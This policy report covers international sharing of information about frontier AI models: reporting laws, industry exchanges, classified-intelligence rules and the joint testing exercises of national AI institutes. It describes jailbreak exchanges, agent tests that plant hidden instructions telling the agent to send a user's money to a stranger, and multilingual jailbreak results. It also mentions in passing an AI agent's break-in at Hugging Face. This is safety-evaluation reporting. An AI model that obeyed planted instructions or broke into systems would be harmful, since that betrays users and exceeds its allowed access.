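| Executive Order 14409 | Access to covered frontier models | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | NSA and other US agencies | Nondisclosure rules apply; position of foreign governments unclear |
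| UK AI Security Institute | Access for tests | Often before release | The institute | Depends on agreement with the company |
| EU AI Act and code | Notice of large models; risk reports; serious incidents | Two weeks; around release; 2 to 15 days | European Commission's AI Office | Allowed to foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of internal risks | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency; usually every three months | Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety agency in an emergency | Incident reports may go to the US federal government; no foreign recipient listed |
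| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No express provision |
| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, threats and capabilities of concern | Continuously | Member companies | No route to any government yet |

The EU can thus require information about an American model, while the US government can only request it. The AI Act is also the only law in the table that expressly allows officials to share confidential information with foreign regulators. But its duties apply only to models on the European market, so a model that a company keeps for its own researchers in San Francisco may not be covered.

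### Incidents and software flaws

A government can use incident reports to learn about problems that testers did not think to look for. The reports can help prevent repeat failures, reveal new risks and show whether safeguards work, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Companies had little in place for reporting incidents before the state laws took effect. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no information on an OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents.

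The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reports go one way, to an authority, after a defined event, while information sharing is continuous, goes in several directions, and suits near misses that fall short of an official threshold. The Forum wants to keep the two separate because it expects companies to say less in a sharing group if what they say can trigger a legal duty to report. This argument is plausible, but it also serves the interests of the Forum's members, which are AI companies.

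The US government now has a dedicated channel for flaws in ordinary software. Executive Order 14409 called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, and the White House (2026) announced it in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with companies that volunteer. The law firm Wiley Rein describes the process in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Participants send in flaws they have found with AI, and Gold Eagle removes duplicates and checks that the rest are real. It notifies software makers through a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University and sends validated information, in order of priority, to the organisations that need to act on it. The order matters because AI now finds flaws faster than many organisations can repair them.

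Gold Eagle may also give officials an indirect measure of AI progress, since a sudden rise in the number or difficulty of the flaws would suggest that some model had improved. This would not show which model, unless the company chose to identify it. Gold Eagle does not handle break-ins in progress, which still go through the existing reporting channels. Its value depends on whether companies trust it enough to contribute, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. When the White House announced the launch, it published no figures on what Gold Eagle had received.

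### What companies tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 covers some of the most sensitive information that companies exchange. Six companies took part in its first year: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members may tell each other about dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons, hacking and autonomous action. They may use what they learn only for safety and security, for instance to improve their tests or to detect attackers.

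By February 2026, Frontier Model Forum members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of "jailbreaks", which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* adds that members used the material to develop guidance and test data for questions that could serve either research or an attack. The Forum says the exchange led to concrete security improvements, but outsiders can't check this because it has not published how many reports members sent or an example of an attack they stopped.

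In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would also use the Forum to counter the copying of their models by distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. The copier gains much of the strong model's ability without stealing the weights or paying for the original research. One company may see only a few thousand suspicious questions from a group of accounts, but several companies can recognise a campaign by sharing what they have seen. The three firms said they would detect Chinese copying efforts and report on them publicly, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

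This exchange is the channel with the widest scope for early warnings, but in May 2026 governments could not see what was shared through it, and the Forum was only exploring how to share with them. The exchange's categories would fit a case like the Hugging Face break-in better than most official routes do, because they include offensive hacking and model autonomy and do not require that anyone be hurt or that a model be near release.

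### Antitrust, liability and commercial secrets

Antitrust law makes companies cautious even with each other. Competitors that exchange information about prices, costs or release plans may start coordinating instead of competing. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break the law, but they made an exception for information that reveals business details or affects prices. FDD, a Washington research institute, argues that efforts to prevent distillation come close to this exception, because companies may have to share large amounts of data about their users. Sharing information about a planned training run would probably come even closer.

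A company that reports a failure may also be creating evidence for a lawsuit against it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats and defences, and gives them some protection from antitrust claims and regulators. But Congress wrote it for attacks on computer systems, so it does not obviously cover a finding that a model can help make a pathogen. FDD wants Congress to extend the Act explicitly to AI companies' cooperation with each other and with the government. The Act was also due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, so Wiley Rein advised companies considering Gold Eagle to seek contractual protection as well.

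Commercial secrecy restricts what officials can do with the information they obtain. The law protects a trade secret only as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so companies insist on nondisclosure terms. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. An official therefore needs that authority to show an ally a company's unpublished test results, and the simplest way to get it is usually to ask the company.

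In July 2025 the administration proposed a centre where AI companies could share information about threats with each other and with the government. In February 2026 a senior CISA official said there was no timeline for creating it. Gold Eagle has since begun handling software flaws, but not jailbreaks, distillation or dangerous capabilities in biology.

### What intelligence agencies add

US law restricts what the NSA may collect about American companies, so it mostly has to ask them for access. Kosiba said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". He did not specify whether this meant using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or testing an unreleased system. A national security memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June supports the request. It calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directs agencies to guard frontier models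 and data centres against foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

An agency that uses a model in its own work can learn things that a standard test would miss. Defense One, citing *The New York Times*, reported that the NSA has used versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 when another arm of the government cut it off during the export control dispute between Anthropic and the administration.

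Intelligence agencies also warn companies about foreign threats. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory about Chinese companies that were distilling American models on an industrial scale. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that by December the NSA was working with AI companies against foreign spying. The agency would not say whether it had also asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, as other reports that week had claimed.

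## How governments pass secret information to each other

A government that learns what an unreleased model can do may want to warn its allies, but it cannot supervise the foreign officials who will read the warning. States have therefore agreed on rules about who may see each other's secrets, how to store them and whom to tell. These rules are much older than frontier AI, and they largely determine how quickly and widely governments can share a warning about a model.

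### Treaties, levels and clearances

A bilateral security agreement is a treaty in which two governments promise to protect each other's secrets. The UK and Hungary have one that came into force in October 2024, and its text is public (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Agreement concerning the Protection of Classified Information*, 2026). It does not oblige either country to share anything. It covers information or assets in any form that either government decides to protect, so test results and copies of a model's weights would qualify.

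Countries classify their secrets differently, so the treaty between the UK and Hungary sets out which levels correspond. UK TOP SECRET matches Hungary's "Szigorúan titkos!" and UK SECRET matches "Titkos!". Hungary's next level down, "Bizalmas!", has no British equivalent, so British officials normally protect it as UK SECRET. Guidance from the UK government (2020) likewise treats American defence material marked either US SECRET or US CONFIDENTIAL as UK SECRET. British recipients must also leave the American marking on the document, so later readers can see whose secret it is.

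To read material classified SECRET or above, a person normally needs a work-related reason to see it and a security clearance, which a government grants after a background check. Governments that share secrets rely on each other's checks. Under a 1961 UK–US agreement, employees with British clearances may see classified American defence equipment and data, as the US government noted in connection with its arms export rules. Nationality can matter too. A cleared official with British and Canadian citizenship may read Hungarian material at SECRET without special permission, but the UK needs Hungary's written approval before showing them TOP SECRET material. Rules like this could make it awkward to share information about AI, because many of the people who understand frontier models work outside the country where they were born.

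Private companies need clearances for their premises as well as their staff. A British official who wants to discuss secret work at a Hungarian company normally has to apply 20 working days in advance, which is about four weeks and almost as long as the 30-day US review of a covered frontier model.

No court enforces the treaty. The two governments settle disputes by talking, and either can leave with six months' notice, although both must keep protecting the information they have already received. If one government is careless, the main penalty is that the other stops sharing.

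### Originator control and markings

Under originator control, whoever supplied secret information decides who else may receive it. Hungary may pass a British secret to another Hungarian government body that needs it, but only for the purpose Britain agreed to. Hungary needs written approval before telling another country, a company without a suitable contract or the public. AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the UK and the United States, followed the same rule in its first agreement on submarine reactors. According to Security & Defence PLuS's *Exchange of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information Agreement (ENNPIA)* (2022), each country could share its own reactor secrets with outsiders but not those of its partners. States accept this because they want the same control over their own secrets.

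American agencies use markings to control who may see a report. NOFORN, short for "no foreign nationals", keeps a report from all foreign governments and citizens. REL TO, followed by a list of countries, permits release to those countries. ORCON, short for "originator controlled", means a reader must ask the agency that wrote the report before passing it on.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence* (2015), the main US rules on giving intelligence to foreigners are in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, dated March 2013 and made public in 2015. Under these rules, agencies should use restrictive markings as little as possible. Before intelligence is shared, a designated official must find that sharing it will benefit the United States and that the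 recipient is likely to protect it. The official can let a foreign colleague read a report without keeping a copy ("disclosure") or hand over a copy ("release"). If an agency needs permission to share another agency's report, the agency that wrote it should normally answer within seven working days and explain any refusal in writing. Appeals can go up to the Director of National Intelligence.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* bars US agencies from passing on another government's intelligence without that government's consent. If Britain gives the United States intelligence about an AI model, the United States can't share it with Japan until Britain agrees.

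To reach more readers, an agency can write a tearline, a version of a report that keeps the substance but leaves out sources and methods. The name refers to paper reports whose lower part an official could tear off and pass on. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* requires a tearline for most ORCON reports that contain information about threats. A tearline may omit details, but it must be consistent with the full report and reach the same conclusion. Agencies generally have seven days to answer a routine request for a tearline and 24 hours for an urgent one.

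### An invented case: a model that finds software flaws

In an invented case, Tarn, an American AI company, plans to give trusted partners access to a new model in 30 days. During testing, the model finds 12 serious flaws in a remote-access program that hospitals and power companies use in dozens of countries, and it writes working attacks for four of the flaws. Tarn tells the NSA, whose secret tests show that the model is a covered frontier model. The NSA now has Tarn's commercial secrets, details of flaws in another company's software, and its own classified assessment. It could send each audience a different selection of this information.

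| Audience | What the message could contain | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Tarn's name and release date, the model's test scores, the 12 flaws | Training methods, the weights, probably the NSA's exact threshold |
| G7 or NATO | A warning that a new model can break into remote-access software, with advice on which systems to isolate | Tarn's name, the test scores, the unrepaired flaws |
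| The public | Patches, a description of each repaired flaw, advice to install updates faster | The NSA's assessment, and the model itself until Tarn announces it |

The case for telling Britain is strong. British hospitals use the same program, the UK has long protected American secrets, and British testers might share their own results in return, which the US criteria count as a benefit. The most likely obstacle is Tarn. The nondisclosure rules in Executive Order 14409 would apply, and the order, as published in the Federal Register, has no provision on telling allies. American companies also count as "US persons" under intelligence rules, so agencies need specific authority to release non-public intelligence about them. Tarn could consent, but it might refuse because British officials would learn its release plans and might one day regulate it or buy from its competitors.

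Originator control still applies after the report reaches London. British officials could probably brief other parts of their government, but they would need American approval to warn a private power company, even though it is the company that has to disconnect the program.

Sharing with a wider group makes each of these problems worse. NATO at least has common classification levels and security rules for its 32 members, so the United States could send one report to all of them. The G7 has no permanent secretariat or classification system, so the United States would have to rely on its separate arrangements with each member. The G7's talks about trusted partners concern access to models, not intelligence sharing. In either group, the NSA would have to write for the member least able to keep a secret, so it would send a tearline. Readers might still identify Tarn with its name removed, since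 only a few companies could have built such a model.

The deadlines also favour American readers, because an agency has to answer within 24 hours only if there is an imminent threat to the United States or its people. A request made only to protect Italian hospitals would normally fall under the seven-day limit, although the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* sets separate rules for emergencies.

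The main obstacle to telling the public is that the software hasn't been repaired. If the NSA described the flaws before the maker had a patch, it would help attackers more than defenders. Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws, could pass them to the maker, and the patch could then protect a hospital anywhere in the world without any government releasing a secret. But the hospital still wouldn't be warned that the next AI model may find hundreds more flaws.

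The NSA could declassify that warning. The war in Ukraine offers a precedent. The National Intelligence University (2024), a US college for intelligence staff, links public warnings in that war to evacuation planning, alternative supply chains and joint cyber defences. Tarn could also publish its own test results first, since US agencies can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra in August, before releasing the model. A foreign government outside the inner circle might therefore learn of a dangerous model from a company's website before it heard from an ally.

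### What the Five Eyes have done on AI

The Five Eyes have the closest arrangements of this kind, but their published work on AI is mostly general advice. In a statement of 22 June 2026, their cyber security agencies told organisations to reduce their exposure to the internet, install patches faster, replace unsupported systems, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for break-ins. The agencies acknowledged that none of this was new. Six officials signed the statement, one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and two from the United States, representing CISA and the NSA.

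The statement named no model and gave no test result. The agencies may have compared secret assessments before they agreed on a forecast of "months", but the public cannot tell how much evidence they shared or whether all five had seen the same tests. The statement was useful in practice because it gave banks in Auckland and Toronto the same advice on the same day, from agencies that could not easily have published their reasons.

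The home affairs, interior and security ministers of the five countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. According to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they discussed which characteristics of an AI model might require additional government scrutiny. They published no criteria, and the communiqué does not record that they agreed on any. It also does not indicate whether they discussed hacking ability, help with weapons, training compute or something else.

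The ministers also shared lessons from their national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis to find out who would do what. The communiqué does not describe the scenarios or the lessons. Such exercises can be easier to share than test results, because an invented crisis need not contain a company's secrets. They can also reveal practical problems before a real crisis, such as officials not knowing who is allowed to approve a tearline at the weekend.

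Even so, the ministers' focus had changed. The UK government's *Five Country Ministerial 2024 Communique* (2024) discussed AI mainly in terms of malware, disinformation, abusive images and the frameworks each country was building. Two years later, the ministers were discussing what might make a particular model a matter for governments. If they want a common standard, they will have to address the classification of the American threshold for cyber capability. Allies could adopt the threshold only if the United States shared it with them, and they could not publish it without American permission.

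In October two Five Eyes members, the UK and Canada, went further by promising to exchange more information on frontier AI, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting" (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). They also plan regular exchanges on capabilities and new risks, and may coordinate tests. The agreement builds on cooperation between their civilian AI institutes, so it could connect people who test models with intelligence channels. These are still plans, however, and neither government has published an example of a report shared this way.

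### How Britain lost and regained American nuclear secrets

The United States once cut off a close ally from its most sensitive technology and later reversed that decision. In 1943 Britain and the United States merged their atomic bomb projects, and in 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed to continue working together after the war. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and when a British officer raised the agreement that June, the Americans could not find their copy.

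Few members of Congress knew of these promises when they debated atomic energy in 1946. Many wanted to keep the bomb an American monopoly, and the arrest of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, suggested that allies could not keep secrets. The resulting Atomic Energy Act banned the transfer of nuclear weapons data to any foreign country, with death as the maximum penalty.

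Britain responded by building its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The two countries had resumed a limited exchange of information in 1948, when the United States wanted uranium ore stored in Britain. Britain gave up its right to a say in the use of nuclear weapons in return for this exchange. Records published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian show that the relationship already included originator control, as Britain was to seek American consent before giving other countries information of American or joint origin. In 1949 and 1950 the two sides discussed a closer arrangement, under which Britain would limit its programme and receive American bombs. The talks collapsed after British police arrested another spy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, in February 1950.

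By the end of 1957, the Soviet threat looked greater and Britain looked like a more capable ally. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik in October, and Britain had successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November. Also in October, President Dwight Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, declared that national self-sufficiency was "out of date", and Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law, according to the text held by The American Presidency Project. A newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past said the administration expected a "stiff battle" but hoped Sputnik would help indirectly.

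Congress agreed in 1958, but on narrower terms than the administration had wanted. It allowed exchanges of nuclear weapons data only with countries that had made substantial progress of their own, and only Britain qualified. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called the change satisfactory "though not quite what we had wanted", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July. At a meeting that August, the Americans described nine weapon designs and the British seven. One British scientist estimated that his side had gained two years of knowledge, and the US Atomic Energy Commission found that some British advances would help the United States too.

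The agreement is still in force. The country that supplies information may specify which categories of people can see it, and the recipient may not give it to another country without authorisation, according to the text in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes*. Within a year the United States had signed more restricted agreements with other allies, including Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey, according to *Mutual Defense and NATO*.

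For AI, this history suggests that even a close ally may lose access if a spy scandal breaks while the leading country believes it has nothing to gain from sharing. It also suggests that promises between heads of government are fragile when the legislature does not know about them. The United States resumed sharing with Britain when it feared a rival and found that Britain had useful knowledge of its own. Britain already had the bomb by then, so secrecy protected less than it had in 1946.

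AI differs from nuclear weapons in who owns the knowledge. In 1946 the US government controlled nearly all American knowledge of nuclear weapons, so one act of Congress could stop the government from sharing it with Britain and another could let sharing resume. Private companies hold most knowledge of frontier AI, so a treaty between Washington and London would not by itself give either government a company's training methods or unpublished test results. A quarrel between the two governments also would not automatically stop OpenAI or Anthropic from working with British testers, although Washington could try to stop them with export controls.

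Nuclear and AI information also differ in what an ally can do with them. A warhead design helps its recipient build weapons, whereas details of a software flaw can help every user of the software repair it. The exchange of nuclear information took 12 years to recover. Leading open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so even a one-year break in sharing information about AI would span several generations of models.

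### Exclusion, scrutiny and leaks

The Five Eyes countries have only about 6% of the world's people. A flaw in common software can endanger a hospital in Brazil or Kenya as much as one in Canada, but the Canadian government is far more likely to get an early warning. Excluding other countries may also put the members at risk, because an attacker can break into a network in an excluded country and use it to reach theirs.

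Sharing a report with more governments makes a leak more likely. If each government independently had a 1% chance of leaking a given report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five governments and more than 27% with NATO's 32. The damage would depend on what leaked. A tearline advising hospitals to isolate their remote-access software would do little harm, but leaked instructions for attacking an unrepaired flaw could do a great deal. This favours giving many countries a short warning and only a few the technical details, and it weakens the case for telling most countries nothing.

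Allies would also be relying on NSA tests that lack outside checks. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the decision to have an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI significant. Because the NSA's findings start out secret, an ally's parliament or independent scientists may be unable to examine a judgment their government relies on. Tearlines make this worse by omitting much of the evidence a recipient would need to judge how reliable a warning is. If two allies receive the same warning and each repeats it without naming the source, a third country may mistake it for two independent assessments.

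A leak can end an exchange, as Fuchs's arrest ended the nuclear talks of 1950. With AI, companies as well as governments can stop sharing. Tarn gave its information to the NSA voluntarily, and if details of its model appeared in a British newspaper, it could refuse to show the NSA its next one. The United States would then lose its early warning because it had shared Tarn's information with an ally.

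## Joint testing by national AI institutes

National AI institutes can share findings more freely than intelligence agencies because much of what they exchange is not secret. Two institutes testing a downloadable model with public questions need no security clearances, and neither needs the other's permission to publish. Originator control matters only when a company or government supplies something confidential, such as early access to a model. The institutes have therefore done most of their published joint work on released models, and have mainly examined whether the same test gives the same result in different countries.

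### A network of ten members

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although Chinese companies build many of the leading open-weight models. In its mission statement, the network described its members as technical organisations and promised a new phase of cooperation on AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

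A year later the members dropped "safety" from the group's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name suits a group that had mostly compared testing methods, but the stated purpose also changed, to building trust so that businesses and governments adopt AI. The United States also wants to "counter authoritarian influence", which NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives as one reason for CAISI to take part.

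In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice. They had not published a joint test for a year. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for exercises after July 2025 and found none. The network's most recent published test is about nine months older than Claude Mythos Preview. The three exercises are now useful mainly for what they revealed about testing.

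### The pilot: one model, three sets of scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose easy public tests in order to study the process of joint testing. One test, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. Another, SQuAD2.0, checks reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer.

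| Institute | Maths score | Reading score | Instructions in the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% | Basic, with four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% | Basic, with no examples |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% | Detailed, asking for step-by-step reasoning |

The three teams compared their code and transcripts and traced the gap in the maths scores to technical faults in how the software extracted the model's final answer and in the limits on how long the model could reason. The gap in the reading scores came from a deliberate choice. The American team had spent more time refining its instructions, so it got a higher score from the same model. Neither score is wrong, but a government that saw only one of them could misjudge the model by almost ten percentage points.

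The American team also tested the model in 14 languages, using worked examples in English. The model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba, and the members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests.

### The second exercise: ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which the network first published in February 2025. It included language tests and a cybersecurity strand. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists every member except the United States as taking part in the language tests. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore's institute then used them to test two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Human graders and a third AI model judged whether each answer was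 acceptable.

On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report doesn't identify which model got which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

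The AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, a model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

Local law also affected the grading, because an answer that broke the rules in one country could be harmless in another. Canada's institute translated prompts into Cantonese for readers in Hong Kong but graded the answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt meant to test for copyright violations concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

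### The third exercise: agents, fraud and hacking

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine members took part. The United States was not among them, although the hacking tests used software CAISI had written.

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed these by finishing the task without obeying the instruction. A larger closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and a smaller open-weight model passed 23%.

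These rates are much lower than the scores in the second exercise, but an agent could fail because it couldn't use its tools, not only because it behaved dangerously. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong during execution. But in Farsi, hidden instructions worked less often than in English, apparently because the models struggled with the translated tools. The Canadian testers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

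Small differences between languages could easily be due to chance. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% could vary by about eight percentage points in either direction, and the members ran each test only once. This exercise used two AI judges, and they disagreed with human graders more often than the judge in the second exercise had. Depending on the language, one disagreed on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

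The UK led the hacking strand. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that the EU's AI Office ran these tests with the UK and Australia. They gave two open-weight models 79 puzzles from the Intercode test and 40 harder ones from Cybench. In one set of runs, the models solved 68% and 57% of the Intercode puzzles but only 11% and 8% of the Cybench puzzles. A government that used only Intercode would have been much more worried about the models' hacking ability than one that used only Cybench.

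The testers then changed one setting at a time. Changing the prompts or removing individual tools did not significantly affect success. Making the output more random lowered one model's Intercode score by about 39% but hardly affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text each model could process brought almost no extra successes, though Seah and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models.

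Some of the failures were the testers' fault. One Intercode puzzle gave the wrong file name, which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such technical problems in 40% of one model's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of the other's. A low score on a hacking test can therefore make a model seem less dangerous than it is.

### Who runs the tests

In all three exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of them. Kenya did take on more of the design, grading answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise and writing ten fraud tasks, with their tools, for the third. Singapore ran those tasks and provided the AI judges, which were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

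Canada is a rich country, so money alone doesn't explain the division, and the records don't show whether either country wanted a bigger role. But an institute that has never run the models will find it harder to check another country's result. Smaller exercises may help spread the skill. In January 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* described one involving only Singapore and South Korea.

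### British and American tests before release

The first joint test of an unreleased model involved only the British and American institutes, which examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. They tested its biological, hacking and software skills and the strength of its safeguards. The institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). This let them test more, but it was a weaker check on errors than the pilot, in which three teams ran the same test. Anthropic released the model in October and the institutes published their findings in November, too late to give other governments early warning.

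The two institutes' most visible joint work is now on methods. CAISI hosted the network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the network completed a guide, coordinated by Britain, that builds on a NIST document. Each institute also tests new models under its own agreements with companies. NIST's statement about the network contains nothing about exchanging results from unreleased models, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the 2024 arrangement survives. Britain has been more open about its plans with Canada, which may include staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office.

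### What institutes can safely share

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes sorting information into three tiers to decide what to give the network. The tier depends on whether the information includes a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build a more capable model or misuse an existing one.

| Tier | Examples | What has happened since |
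|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Testing standards, test software, definitions of an AI incident | The network has published a guide, and members use each other's software |
| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Results on released models, detailed test methods, forecasts | The network has published results, often without linking them to a named model |
| "High Trust": share only with chosen allies, if at all | Results on unreleased models, early access, reports of break-ins at AI companies, model weights | Companies have published some of this themselves |

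The advice on the first tier has worked well. The British and Singaporean institutes have made their test software, Inspect and Moonshot, available to everyone, and the pilot used both. Thurnherr also warned that institutes which share everything might all adopt the same methods and make the same mistakes. The pilot supports this warning, since Singapore found its fault only because three teams did the same work separately.

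The institutes have been more cautious in the middle tier than the law required. Anyone can download and test Mistral Large, yet the network hid which scores were the model's. This probably helped members agree on publication, but it also made the results less useful to a hospital or ministry choosing a model.

The top tier has been the least predictable. Thurnherr treated the release of such information as the institutes' decision, but companies can release it first, as when OpenAI disclosed Astra's hacking ability and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agent. An institute that learns such information can therefore ask the company to publish it, which may reach more governments than a confidential exchange between allies.

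Test questions about weapons or cyberattacks need more protection than Thurnherr's middle tier provides, which covers detailed methods and the tasks themselves. Canada's institute proposes stricter limits in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026). It would give dangerous test questions only to vetted recipients who need them, and tell everyone else how it built and checked the test. It names the network's members as suitable recipients for successful jailbreak methods. It also recommends keeping many ordinary questions private, because developers might train their models on them.

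Canada's institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible unless there is a reason for secrecy. AI companies restrict access by default. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* would widen access to biological test results only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe. This caution is easier to defend when the results include instructions for making a biological agent than when they include only a model's score.

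### What a public finding contains

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Its summary shows how much an institute can publish safely. It names the open models behind the estimate, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both Chinese, but leaves out the test tasks, the individual scores and the names of the closed models, so another institute could not repeat the comparison from it.

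The institute's December report on GPT-6.2 Astra gives more of the context recommended in Canada's guidance, including the number of attempts and the test conditions that favoured the model. Without those details, an ally might have taken the model's perfect record as a forecast of what would happen to its own networks.

### Consent and comparability

The institutes' reliance on companies' consent became a practical problem in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, described reports that the UK institute would not get to test either company's new models. Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute's approach, centred on seeing the most advanced models before release, has been under threat.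 The institute published tests of two OpenAI models in December, so it had not lost access altogether, but both models were already public by then.

This also weakens an assumption behind Thurnherr's tiers, that Britain and the United States know more than other members because frontier companies operate there. Thurnherr thought this advantage might not last, and most members never had it. They can test open-weight models themselves if they have the hardware, but they rely on a company or a better-connected ally for early results on closed models.

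Even a result that an ally shares in full may not hold under another country's test conditions. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore separates how testers prompt a model from how they grade it. Grading should always be the same, but prompting can vary with the purpose of the test. Testers who want to know the most a model can do should look for the prompts that suit it best, while those comparing how models respond to a particular prompt should keep it fixed. By this standard, the American reading score in the pilot was the better estimate of what Llama could do.

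The guide covers only tests with automatic grading and leaves agents, attempts to defeat safeguards and the interpretation of results to other documents. Governments most need comparable findings on these subjects, because the models that alarmed them in 2026 were agents that could break into networks. After the Seoul meeting, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced that the members would turn to agents next.

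## Which allies may use the most capable models

Governments can share every test result and still disagree about who may use a model, because the results can show an ally that the model is good at hacking but not where the ally's own systems are weak. When an American company finds a flaw in a popular browser, users everywhere can install the patch. But nobody outside Denmark is likely to search the software behind a Danish hospital's records, and Danish engineers may miss flaws that an attacker would find unless their model is as good as the attacker's.

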